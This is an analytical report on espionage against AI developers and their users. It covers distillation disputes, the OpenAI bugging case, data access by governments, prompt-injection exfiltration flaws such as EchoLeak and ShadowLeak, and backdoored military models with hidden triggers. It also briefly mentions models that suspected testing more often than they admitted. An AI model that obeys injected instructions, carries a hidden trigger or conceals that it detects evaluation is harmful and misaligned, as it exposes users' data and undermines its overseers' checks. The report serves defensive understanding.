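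China's government calls the accusations groundless and says that distillation is common practice. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common, calling it "a widely used and legitimate training method", which developers routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models. But this doesn't answer the complaint about false accounts. After the sanctions over Ding, China's commerce ministry said more broadly that the country's progress in AI came from long-term research and investment and had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

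No court has tested any of these charges. Anthropic can count accounts and exchanges on its own servers, so its traffic figures are probably sound, but outsiders can't check how it linked the accounts to particular companies. Anthropic can't see what anyone did with the answers. The agencies claim to know which models the outputs went into, which suggests that they have other sources.

### Is distillation an intelligence operation?

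The agencies assess that the Chinese government "likely" knew what the companies were doing. American intelligence analysts conventionally use "likely" to mean a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. If the agencies followed that convention, they see at least a one-in-five chance that the government didn't know. They haven't publicly claimed that it ordered the companies to act.

The subjects the companies chose point to a commercial motive, although they hid who they were and spread their activity to avoid notice, as spies do. Help Net Security's summary of the advisory mentions coding, customer service and legal work. An AI company can sell all three, while an intelligence service has little use for a better customer-service bot. The case for an intelligence operation would be much stronger if investigators found large numbers of questions on matters that a company could never sell, such as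 another country's air defences, or found that the answers went to a state laboratory.

The answers aren't secret in the usual sense either, because the developer sells them to any customer it accepts. A company that lies about its identity to buy them has broken a contract, and perhaps a law, but this isn't espionage in Baker's sense. On the public evidence, the six companies' alleged distillation is unauthorised commercial copying that the Chinese state probably tolerated. Developers can therefore do a lot about it themselves by checking who their customers are and watching for accounts that are active around the clock, which takes quite different skills from catching an agent on the staff.

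### How much of China's progress does it explain?

Nick Andersen, the acting head of CISA, warned that distillation threatens "to close the gap in advancements made by American companies". The advisory also disputes the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reportedly spent on training, because the figure leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek got by distillation. Many headlines implied that the figure covered more than it did. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 said that it covered only the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments. Just Security's article concludes that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone", which is probably correct if the accusations are true.

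Nobody has published a good estimate of distillation's share, but a rough calculation suggests its limits. Assuming the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted averaged 1,000 tokens each, they came to 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 900 times as many. So exchanges on this scale couldn't have replaced the long first stage of training, in which a model learns language and general knowledge. They would matter in the later stages, when developers teach a model to reason, write code and use tools. DeepSeek's results with its own student models show that fairly few good examples can make a big difference in those stages.

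Distillation also can't begin until the teacher model is available, so a company that depends on it will always be some way behind. That could explain why open models lag the best models by about four months, but so could ordinary competition, in which followers read the published research and work hard. A better test may come soon, if American developers manage to shut the distillers out. If the lag then grows, that would suggest that distillation accounted for much of the Chinese companies' progress, while an unchanged lag would suggest that most of it came from elsewhere. The test would be imperfect, since a change in the supply of chips could also affect the lag.

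### Can a rival use what it steals?

Some scholars doubt that stolen knowledge is worth as much as the victims fear. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, a 2019 article in *International Security*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that modern weapons have become so complex that copying them is much harder than it was a century ago. Germany quickly matched Britain's new battleship, the Dreadnought, before the First World War, but China has struggled to match American stealth fighters despite extensive cyber espionage. They argued that this is because much of the necessary skill is unwritten. Teams acquire it by designing, testing and failing over many years, so a hacker can't get it by copying their files.

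Training a large model also takes a lot of unwritten skill. Engineers learn which early signs mean a training run will fail and which results from small experiments will hold at a larger scale. Ding's case gives the objection some support. He had thousands of pages about Google's infrastructure and had worked on it himself, and his company did develop a software platform for training models. But the trial produced no public sign of anything like Google's supercomputer. His lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury that Ding had spent months intending to do things he never did, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). However, one start-up's failure to build a supercomputer within months is weak evidence of what a state or a large company could do with the same files.

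The strongest historical example on the other side is the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium weapon in 1945. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 was a close copy. In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that espionage had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which implies that it saved them two or three years.

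Espionage saved the Soviet Union a good deal of time in building an atomic bomb, but it still took four years after the first American test. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. Its scientists also had to check what the spies sent, in case the Americans had planted errors. A country without physicists good enough to do this would have gained far less from the same papers.

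China's AI developers are in a similar position to those physicists. They already train models that are months behind the best, so they could probably test a stolen training technique quickly and put it to use. Gilli and Gilli's objection is therefore weak for techniques that exist mainly as software, at least when the recipient is a capable laboratory, but much stronger for hardware. A thief with a description of Google's chips would still need a factory that can make them, and running such a factory takes experience that people don't write down.

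The atomic comparison may also exaggerate the possible gain. Theft can't save a country more time than it is behind, and the Soviet Union was years behind, whereas the best Chinese models trail by months. A single theft of know-how would probably save months at most, unless American companies have made discoveries that their public models don't yet reflect. But a service with a well-placed source could save those months again with every new generation of models.

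A state can also get unwritten know-how without stealing anything, by hiring the people who have it. Talent plans are meant to do this, and most engineers who accept their offers break no law. An engineer who also brings the files, as Ding planned to, offers his new backers both written and unwritten knowledge.

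## What can a service learn by spying on an AI developer?

A state can benefit from learning about a rival's AI without stealing any of it. Suppose its intelligence service learns that an American developer is testing a model that finds software flaws far faster than anything on sale. The service can't build the model without the weights or training method, but the state now has some time to repair its own networks before hackers can buy access to something similar.

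This is insight, and it can be hard to separate from the theft of know-how. A service gains insight when an engineer reveals that a new training method worked, and it gains a trade secret if the engineer also explains how to carry the method out. A recording of a single meeting could easily contain both.

### What a state can do with it

The most obvious benefit of spying on an AI developer is early warning of promising research. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI had an internal project called Q*, which some of its staff thought might be a breakthrough. According to later Reuters reports, that work led to o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek published its own reasoning model four months later. A service with a good source inside OpenAI could have told its country's developers in 2023 which line of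 research was producing results. They would still have had to find the method, but they could have stopped working on less promising research.

Insight can also change how a state spends its money. From 1979 until his arrest in 1985, Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow radar design bureau, gave the CIA documents on the radars of Soviet fighter aircraft. They were valuable mainly because they showed what the radars could and couldn't do. Barry Royden, a CIA officer, wrote in the agency's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 2003 that the documents had led the US Air Force to reverse course on a $70 million electronics package for a fighter. A government about to spend billions on chips for a larger training run would similarly want to know whether its rival's last large run was worth the cost.

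Tolkachev's documents exposed weaknesses too, and an AI developer has many records that would do the same. Its security team keeps lists of gaps it hasn't closed, and its testers keep lists of prompts that still get past a model's safeguards. A thief who wants each new model as it appears also needs to know when training will finish and which servers will hold it. So insight is often a first step towards one of the other aims.

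In a negotiation, it helps to know how far the other side will go. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Japan insisted on being allowed 70 per cent of America's battleship tonnage. American codebreakers read a telegram in which Tokyo told its delegates that they could settle for 60 per cent if they had to. The American delegation held out for 60 and got it.

Governments now bargain with each other over chips and export rules, and with AI companies over investment. A state that wants a developer to build a data centre on its territory would like to know what other states have offered. A state that controls chip exports would like to know how short of chips its rival's developers are, because offering to lift a ban that hardly hurts them would gain it little in return. These uses are inferred from older espionage, and no public case proves that a state has used secret knowledge of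 an AI developer in these ways.

### How much is already public

A service can learn a lot about a developer for the price of a subscription, which lets it test the current model for as long as it likes. Developers also publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what they found, and government institutes such as AISI publish some of their own test results.

| What the service wants to know | What it can find openly | What it needs a source for |
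|---|---|---|
| What released models can do | Its own tests, system cards, outside evaluations | Results without safeguards, and tests the developer left out |
| What unreleased models can do | Hints in interviews and press leaks | Test scores and release dates |
| Training plans | Satellite images of data centres, building permits, job advertisements | The size, date and purpose of the next training run |
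| Contracts with governments | Announcements and procurement records | Terms, secret uses and negotiating positions |
| Security gaps | Published commitments, job advertisements | The findings of the developer's own reviews |

Public documents leave out a lot. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, the hardware and amount of computing used in training, and how the company assembled the data, citing competition as one reason. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but outsiders learned little from the announcements about how the military would use the models.

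Job advertisements reveal some of a company's worries. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that AI companies are hiring former spies, and quotes an advertisement for a security engineer that describes Anthropic as "one of the most interesting targets in the world" for states and advanced criminals.

The information that remains secret is mostly about the future, and it loses its value quickly. A test score for an unreleased model is useful only until the model goes on sale, and a negotiating position is useful only until the deal is signed. A service that wants this kind of information therefore needs a source who keeps reporting.

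Insight into a developer is also useful to many more states than stolen weights or techniques, which take chips and engineers to exploit. A state only needs to be negotiating with a developer to benefit from knowing its negotiating position. Many governments that could never train a frontier model are customers, investors or hosts of data centres.

### The breach of OpenAI's forum

In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The report relied on unnamed people who knew about the incident.

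OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the hack in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. No information about customers or partners was stolen, and the executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI, later sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI told the newspaper that it disagreed with his account of its security.

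If the executives were right about the hacker, this wasn't an intelligence operation. But outsiders can't check how they reached that view, and by not telling the FBI, the executives gave up the best chance to test it. A state's hackers could have read the same forum and learned which projects excited the staff and which were in trouble, all without accessing the weights.

### The recording device at OpenAI

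The most detailed public allegations of eavesdropping on an AI developer concern Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises a criminal complaint about a recorder found in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI's staff found it on about September 30, 2026, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan, the man arrested, near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. People in the room often discussed most of what a service looking for insight would want: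 unpublished research, product plans, the company's capabilities and priorities, and its dealings with governments.

Authorities arrested Alfozan on October 9, and OpenAI fired him. The company said it had found no sign that anyone had improperly accessed or extracted model weights, source code or customer data, according to Yeni Şafak's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over 'covert recording device'*.

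Prosecutors added in November that they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI during September. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026), whose headline treats the accusation as fact, reports that the files allegedly included AI-generated transcripts, and that his phone held pictures of a confidential "strategic partnership" document. According to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays the Financial Times, prosecutors counted more than 160 hours of recordings, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government.

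Meeting transcripts, like the pages Ding copied, are too small to be stopped by limits on outbound data. At an ordinary speaking pace, 160 hours of talk comes to about 1.4 million words, or roughly 9 megabytes of text.

### The alleged Saudi contacts

Prosecutors say Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. They also say he was in contact with the Saudi communications ministry, including the minister, during August and September. UA.News' *US prosecutors reveal OpenAI case defendant's contacts with Saudi prince* reports that he and the royal were still in touch on October 5, but that prosecutors did not allege in their filing that the royal had told him to plant the device or steal anything.

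The allegation most directly relevant to insight concerns Codex, an OpenAI productivity tool. Antena 3 reports that prosecutors say Alfozan repeatedly asked it about OpenAI's meetings with that ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. He allegedly wanted internal background, such as messages between colleagues, on a visit by ministry officials on September 9. A Saudi negotiator would want this information, but so might an engineer considering a job in the Saudi AI industry.

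The contacts are also ambiguous. Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and well known among people who do business between Silicon Valley and the kingdom, and the minister had attended a round table he hosted. A foreign service might cultivate such a person, but a government with an AI programme would try to hire him even if it had no interest in spying. Prosecutors wrote in October that he might have wanted to enrich himself, to aid a foreign government, or both, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

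His lawyers deny that he has any special or covert ties to the Saudi government or stole trade secrets for it. They describe him as an over-curious tinkerer with no malicious intent. Prosecutors had also pointed to electronic devices in his home, which the lawyers said monitored heat, water use and a cat's litter box, according to Metz and Mekelburg in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*.

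### Where the case stands

The indictment of October 27 accuses Alfozan only of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty on November 6. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, theft of trade secrets or acting as an agent of a foreign government, though in October they said further serious charges might follow. In November they told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had done any of these things, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. One prosecutor said he had trade-secret material on his computer, but an engineer could have such material without stealing it.

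Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail on October 19, partly because the Saudi consulate had offered to pay the whole bond, which would have left Alfozan with little to lose by fleeing. On November 24 the judge said "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" and ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with a GPS ankle monitor and a curfew.

The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, citing Alfozan's ties to Saudi Arabia. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on December 3. Alfozan's lawyer says he is obeying every condition of his release, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). The trial is set for January 20, 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

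The public evidence in this case shows how someone inside a developer could collect insight with little effort, but it doesn't show that Saudi intelligence did so. As in the Ding case, a government that openly recruits engineers may appear to be directing espionage when one of them comes under suspicion, but prosecutors need evidence of more than the recruiting to show that it was.

### The allegation about Nvidia

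A service can also learn about AI developers from their suppliers. Nvidia sells chips to most of them, so its chief executive, Jensen Huang, probably knows how many each has ordered, what the next chips will do and what Nvidia wants from the US government on export rules.

China denies the allegation. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he had not known her to be a spy and did not believe he had given her sensitive information. The Korea Times' *US senators grill Nvidia CEO over affair with alleged Chinese spy* (2026) adds that the Trump administration had assured Nvidia's board that he had not compromised national security. Many senators didn't believe him. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026), one of them, John Kennedy, pointed out that Chinese services sometimes use intermediaries who don't announce themselves as spies.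 This is true, but it shows only that Huang could have been wrong about her.

The testimony most relevant to access to plans is second-hand. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told two House committees behind closed doors that she had asked Jensen Huang for a job handling Nvidia's government relations in China, according to Gregory Meeks, a congressman who heard the testimony (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). Nvidia declined to comment. A person in that job would presumably learn a lot about the company's position on export controls, but plenty of people with no link to a spy agency would want the job too.

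According to KIOS, the officials claim she had "contact" with a Chinese spy agency, which is a much weaker claim than that she worked for one. If she did work for one, the aim may have been to get chips rather than plans, since American authorities are investigating Megaspeed for smuggling chips to China. Jensen Huang testified that he believed smuggling was going on but did not believe Megaspeed was responsible. So far, the public record contains no specific plan or secret that she is supposed to have obtained.

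### Can spying steady a rivalry?

Some espionage may be good for both sides. A state that can't see what its rival is building may assume the worst and race to match it. With good intelligence, it has less reason to race if it learns that the rival is further behind than it feared. Good intelligence also makes it harder for either side to surprise the other.

The best historical support comes from the Cold War. In June 1961 American intelligence credited the Soviet Union with 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By September, helped by photographs from Corona spy satellites, it had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. The "missile gap" that had alarmed American voters in 1960 did not exist. Later arms control agreements depended on satellites because they let each side count the other's launchers without asking permission.

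But the United States didn't slow down much when it learned it was ahead. It had one less reason to be afraid, though domestic politics and the wish to stay ahead remained, and it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled teams competing to build a powerful AI first, and found that the risk of disaster can rise as teams learn more about each other. In the model, each team has a level of capability and chooses how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. The fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely a disaster is.

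A simple case shows why. Two teams each have a capability that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and each chooses a level of precautions from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Each thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, it does best to set its precautions at half that figure, and the chance of disaster is 33 per cent. If both teams know both figures, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. It can be completely safe when far ahead but has to take almost no precautions when the race is close, and the chance of disaster rises to 42 per cent.

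The model is simplified, because spying usually informs only one side and real developers may not think that coming second is as bad as a catastrophe. It still shows a problem with the argument that spying has a steadying effect. The best Chinese AI models trail the American ones by months, so both sides would learn from accurate intelligence that the race is close, which wouldn't reassure either of them.

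Partial knowledge can be worse than ignorance. In 1981 the KGB told its stations abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack, such as lights on late in government offices. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said his colleagues sent alarming reports they didn't believe, because Moscow had asked for them. The reports didn't reassure Moscow, though historians disagree about how close the episode brought the two sides to war.

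AI is especially easy to misread in this way, because a model's abilities are much harder to measure than missile launchers are to count. Reports about Q* in 2023 set off speculation that OpenAI was close to human-level AI, but ten months later it released a model whose strengths were mathematics and programming. A recording from an executive's meeting room can mislead in the same way, because it mixes what the company's tests have found with what people hope their next model will do and what they would like investors or ministers to believe. A cautious analyst who heard only the hopes might well advise his government to speed up its own AI development.

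Another risk is that discovery of the spying adds to pressure for a faster AI race. After Alfozan's arrest, Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that the case underscored "why winning the global super intelligence race is a national security prerogative". Alfozan was an engineer from a friendly country, and nobody had charged him with spying. If the FBI caught a Chinese officer doing the same thing, American officials would probably call for a faster race, whatever Beijing had learned from the recordings.

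Spying is therefore most likely to stabilize the AI rivalry when one side is well behind, the other side knows it, and no spies are caught. Governments could get some of the same reassurance with less risk by sharing test results, although neither could be sure that the other had left nothing out.

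## How can an AI system be used to spy on the people who use it?

A spy who can read what an AI company's customers type learns about thousands of organisations beyond the company itself, including some the spy could never have got into. Officials ask assistants to tidy up briefings, engineers paste in code that won't run, and soldiers ask for help with reports. These requests reveal more than web searches, which are usually a few words long, because people have to explain their situation to get useful help from an assistant.

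Many assistants can now also work as agents that carry out tasks for the user, such as searching a mailbox, opening files or sending messages. An intelligence service that controls an agent, even briefly, may gain access to documents the user never uploaded.

There are three ways to get at this material. The provider's home government can demand it, an intruder can read stored conversations, or an outsider can trick the assistant into passing on what it can see.

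### What a month of prompts reveals

Employers often tell staff not to upload confidential documents to an AI assistant, but this protects less than it seems to. If 400 officials at a trade ministry each sent ten prompts every working day, a foreign service with access to those prompts could collect about 88,000 a month. Even without attachments or answers, it would have the typed text, the account names and the times.

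| What an official types | What the service could infer |
|---|---|
| "Cut the attached to one page, but keep our fallback of an eight-year phase-out for dairy tariffs" | How far the ministry will go in a negotiation |
| "Make this letter to the Brazilians firmer, but leave out the court case" | A dispute, and a subject the ministry wants to avoid |
| "How much notice must a country give to leave this agreement?" | Somebody is considering withdrawal |
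| "Why does this login script fail on the old payroll server?" | An outdated system that hackers could try |
| "How do I ask for a posting at home? My son's treatment is expensive" | An official with money worries whom a recruiter could approach |

A spy can also learn from the pattern of use. If a ministry's questions about dairy rise from five a day to 60 in the third week of trade talks, and many arrive after ten at night, the talks are probably close to a deal. If six officials who have never worked on fisheries all start asking about the subject, the ministry has probably set up a team to work on it.

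Reading all these prompts would once have taken a team of analysts. At 40 words each, they come to about 4.7 million tokens, which a model could process for less than $25 at the running cost RAND estimated.

The service could still misread these prompts, which are better evidence of what a ministry is working on than of what it will decide. The official who asked about leaving the agreement, for example, may have been writing a note on why leaving would be a mistake.

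### Demands from the provider's government

Most public concern has been about DeepSeek. According to its privacy policy, as summarised in Tom's Guide's *DeepSeek just got banned from federal agencies*, the company collects prompts, chat histories, uploaded files, photos and voice inputs, and stores personal data in China. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Chinese intelligence services could therefore probably get a user's prompts, and the user would be unlikely to find out.

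The firmest finding about where users' prompts have gone comes from South Korea, whose data protection regulator said in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent them to another Chinese company, Volcano Engine (ABS-CBN's *S. Korea says DeepSeek transferred data to Chinese company without consent*). Volcano Engine is a cloud provider affiliated with TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, though DeepSeek said it was legally separate from ByteDance (Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*, 2025). DeepSeek told the regulator that it had sent the prompts to improve the user experience and had stopped on April 10 (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules*). The finding concerns a transfer between two companies, not to the Chinese state.

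Other claims have less evidence to support them. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Bans Use of DeepSeek on Government Devices* reports that South Korea's intelligence agency accused DeepSeek of collecting keyboard input patterns, which could help identify individuals. It also reports that two members of the US Congress cited research showing that DeepSeek could share user data with China Mobile, a state-owned company. This claim is about what the software could do, and doesn't show that China Mobile received any data.

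Several governments restricted DeepSeek without waiting for better evidence. Italy blocked the app in January 2025 because it lacked information about how personal data was used, and Taiwan and Australia barred it from government use the following month, according to Newsmax's *Governments Turn the Heat Up on DeepSeek* (2026). The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products on July 24, 2026, but published the order only in October, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). DHS warned that prompts, alone or combined with public data, "could produce actionable intelligence" on Americans or government programmes. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence also issued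 orders, without giving reasons. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of using national security to politicise trade and technology.

None of these governments appears to have published evidence that a Chinese service has read a foreign user's prompts. A ministry can justify a ban without it, because a leaked secret can't be recovered and switching to another assistant costs fairly little.

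The American order is harder to justify where it covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models. Those models are open, so a supplier can run them on its own servers without sending prompts to China. The case against those products therefore depends on DHS's other warning, that the models themselves may contain malware or security flaws. But according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the research DHS cited found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Flaws in the app are weak evidence of flaws in the models.

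The US government may also want the data that American providers hold. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA collected foreigners' emails and chats from American internet companies, under a law that compelled the companies to help. In February 2025 India's finance ministry asked its staff to avoid both ChatGPT and DeepSeek for official work, Newsmax reports. This makes sense for a country other than the United States or China, since either government may want its data.

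### The precedent of Crypto AG

Western intelligence services ran the best-documented operation of this kind through Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, agreed to secretly buy the company for about $5.75 million, according to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Daily Herald as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. The company sold secure machines to friendly governments and rigged ones to the rest. The rigging sometimes cut the time to break a code from months to seconds. At times in the 1980s, Crypto's machines accounted for about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages the NSA decoded. The BND left in the early 1990s, but the CIA continued until 2018.

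The evidence for this is unusually good. Reporters obtained the CIA's own history of the operation, and American and German officials didn't dispute the document's authenticity. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company, SecurityWeek reported.

Most of Crypto's employees didn't know who owned the company or that its machines were rigged. An AI provider's staff could likewise give honest assurances that were wrong. The Soviet Union and China were suspicious and never bought the machines, but American spies still learned a great deal about both by reading the messages of countries that dealt with them. A government that bans a foreign AI assistant is exposed in the same way if its contractors and allies keep using it.

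However, Crypto AG's customers trusted it partly because it was Swiss, and the CIA had to hide its ownership, whereas DeepSeek is openly Chinese. The NSA also had to rig Crypto's machines and then intercept the messages. An AI provider receives readable prompts when people use its service normally, so its government doesn't need to buy the company secretly or weaken the product. But a cautious customer can now run an open model on its own computers. The CIA's history is evidence only of what Western services did, so it can't show that China is doing something similar through DeepSeek.

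### Stolen conversations

An intruder can spy on users without the provider's cooperation by breaking into its servers, or by stealing one user's password and reading that person's chat history. In 2023 the security company Group-IB reported finding saved ChatGPT logins from more than 100,000 infected devices in data that criminals were trading. An intelligence service could buy such logins without doing any hacking itself.

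Providers can also expose users' conversations through carelessness. In January 2025 researchers at Wiz, another security company, found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories. DeepSeek secured it after Wiz reported it, and there is no public evidence that a foreign service had found it first.

Stored AI prompts would be as attractive to state hackers as email, which they have already stolen in bulk. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China broke into its cloud service and read American officials' messages, taking about 60,000 from the State Department alone. There is no well-documented case of state hackers stealing AI conversations in bulk.

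A provider can limit the damage by storing less data, though it can't always choose to. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case. The obligation lasted until September.

### Instructions hidden in an email

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the system follows them. It works because a model receives the user's request and the outside material as one stream of text and can't reliably distinguish instructions from information. An intelligence service may need only the user's email address to attempt it, without access to the provider or the user's account.

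The best-known example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security discovered it in January 2025 (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). An outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot could retrieve the email, gather confidential information and send it to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything.

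Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to do anything. The details became public in June. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft said it knew of no attack on a customer.

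The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and can connect to a user's Gmail account. An email with hidden instructions could make Deep Research search the inbox and send what it found to an attacker's website. Because the tool ran on OpenAI's servers, an employer monitoring its own computers might not have detected the theft. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Nobody has publicly identified any victims.

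Researchers found both flaws in products already in use, though neither discovery shows that an intelligence service has used prompt injection. Fixing a particular flaw does not remove the underlying weakness, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never eliminate it.

An intelligence service that could get users' data through a legal demand to the provider would probably prefer that to prompt injection. Prompt injection gets only what the assistant can reach at that moment, and the email that carried it may stay in the victim's mailbox as evidence.

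### Is an agent like an employee who might be turned?

An agent that can read a ministry's files has access that governments normally give only to vetted people. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, argues that intelligence agencies should therefore treat such agents rather like trusted insiders. Agencies should record which data each agent uses and which reports it helps to write, and vet it again at intervals, as they do with cleared staff. If an agent proves unreliable, they should work out which past judgements it affected. Agencies may need to do this soon, as the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency would build AI co-workers into its analysis software within the next couple of years.

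The comparison is weakest for recruitment. Spies recruit people through money, ideology, coercion and ego, and Graves accepts that AI models don't betray anyone for these reasons. A service could still make an AI agent work for it by injecting instructions, or by tampering with the agent's training to give it a hidden loyalty. It could also recruit the administrator who decides what the agent may open. She may well have debts or a grievance, so the ministry still has to vet her in the usual way.

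Recruiting an official can take months and produces one source, but an email with injected instructions that works on one copy of an AI agent will probably work on others with the same settings. An intelligence service could therefore try it on a whole ministry in an afternoon. The service usually loses control of an agent when the task ends, unless the agent has saved the instructions in its memory. Once control has ended, periodic vetting would find nothing, because the agent would be the same as before the attack.

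Vetting is more useful against lasting changes to the model. Graves points out that an agency can pause an AI agent, copy it and examine its internal workings, which it can't do with a human officer. But even this has limits, and she cites Anthropic's finding that two Claude models appeared to suspect more often than they admitted that they were being tested.

Restricting access and keeping logs make sense for AI agents as well as for employees, but screening for loyalty does not suit them. A cleared official would report a letter from a stranger telling her to send secret files to an unknown address, whereas an AI agent might follow the same instruction. A ministry should therefore assume that outsiders will sometimes control its agent, and limit what they could do with it.

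The programmer Simon Willison argued in 2025 that an agent is dangerous if it can read private data, takes in material from outsiders, and can send information out. If it lacks any one of these, an outsider can't use it to steal secrets in this way. An agent that answers a ministry's email needs all three, so the ministry would have to give up that use or have an official check every message before it goes out.

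## How could a service make an AI system fail when it is needed?

A state preparing to fight an army that uses AI may care more about making that army's systems fail at a critical moment than about learning its secrets. The state's intelligence service could tamper with a model during training, years before the fighting. Or its forces could feed an unaltered model misleading inputs on the battlefield.

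A service could make an AI system fail in three ways. It could make the model worse at everything. It could plant a backdoor, so that the model works normally until a particular word, image or situation (the trigger) appears, and then does what the attacker trained it to do. Or it could leave the model intact and feed it false inputs, so that its conclusions are wrong.

| | General loss of quality | Backdoor | False inputs |
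|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | The model | The model | What the model sees |
| When he has to act | Before the model is in use | Before the model is in use | While the model is in use |
| Results in routine tests | Poor | Normal | Normal |
| How the owner recovers | Returns to an earlier version | Finds the trigger or replaces the model | Checks other sources, then trains the model to spot the trick |

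Armies already use false inputs. In 2023 Russia began laying car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the following year that this makes it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. A service can also corrupt a data feed that a system relies on. Drake warns in his War on the Rocks essay that this may be hard to diagnose unless the owner has a verified copy of the original data.

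### Why a delayed failure is worth more

A military opponent would probably value a working backdoor most. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives the example of a drone that performs normally until it detects a certain visual marker, then malfunctions or doesn't engage the target.

Suppose a drone's recognition system normally misses five vehicles in every hundred. A saboteur who raised that to 15 would help his side a little, but in a trial with 500 vehicles the testers would count about 75 misses instead of 25, and they would reject the system. If he instead made the system miss any vehicle with a particular painted mark, the testers would still count about 25, because none of their vehicles would have the mark. His side could then paint the mark on its own vehicles before a war, and the system could miss all of them on the first day.

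An obvious failure also has some value to the adversary. Drake points out that an organisation that discovers a serious error will pause its operations, and that the adversary gains from the delay and doubt. But a pause in peacetime gives the owner time to repair the system. If the system fails in the middle of a battle, the army has no time to repair it and may stop trusting its other AI systems, including the sound ones.

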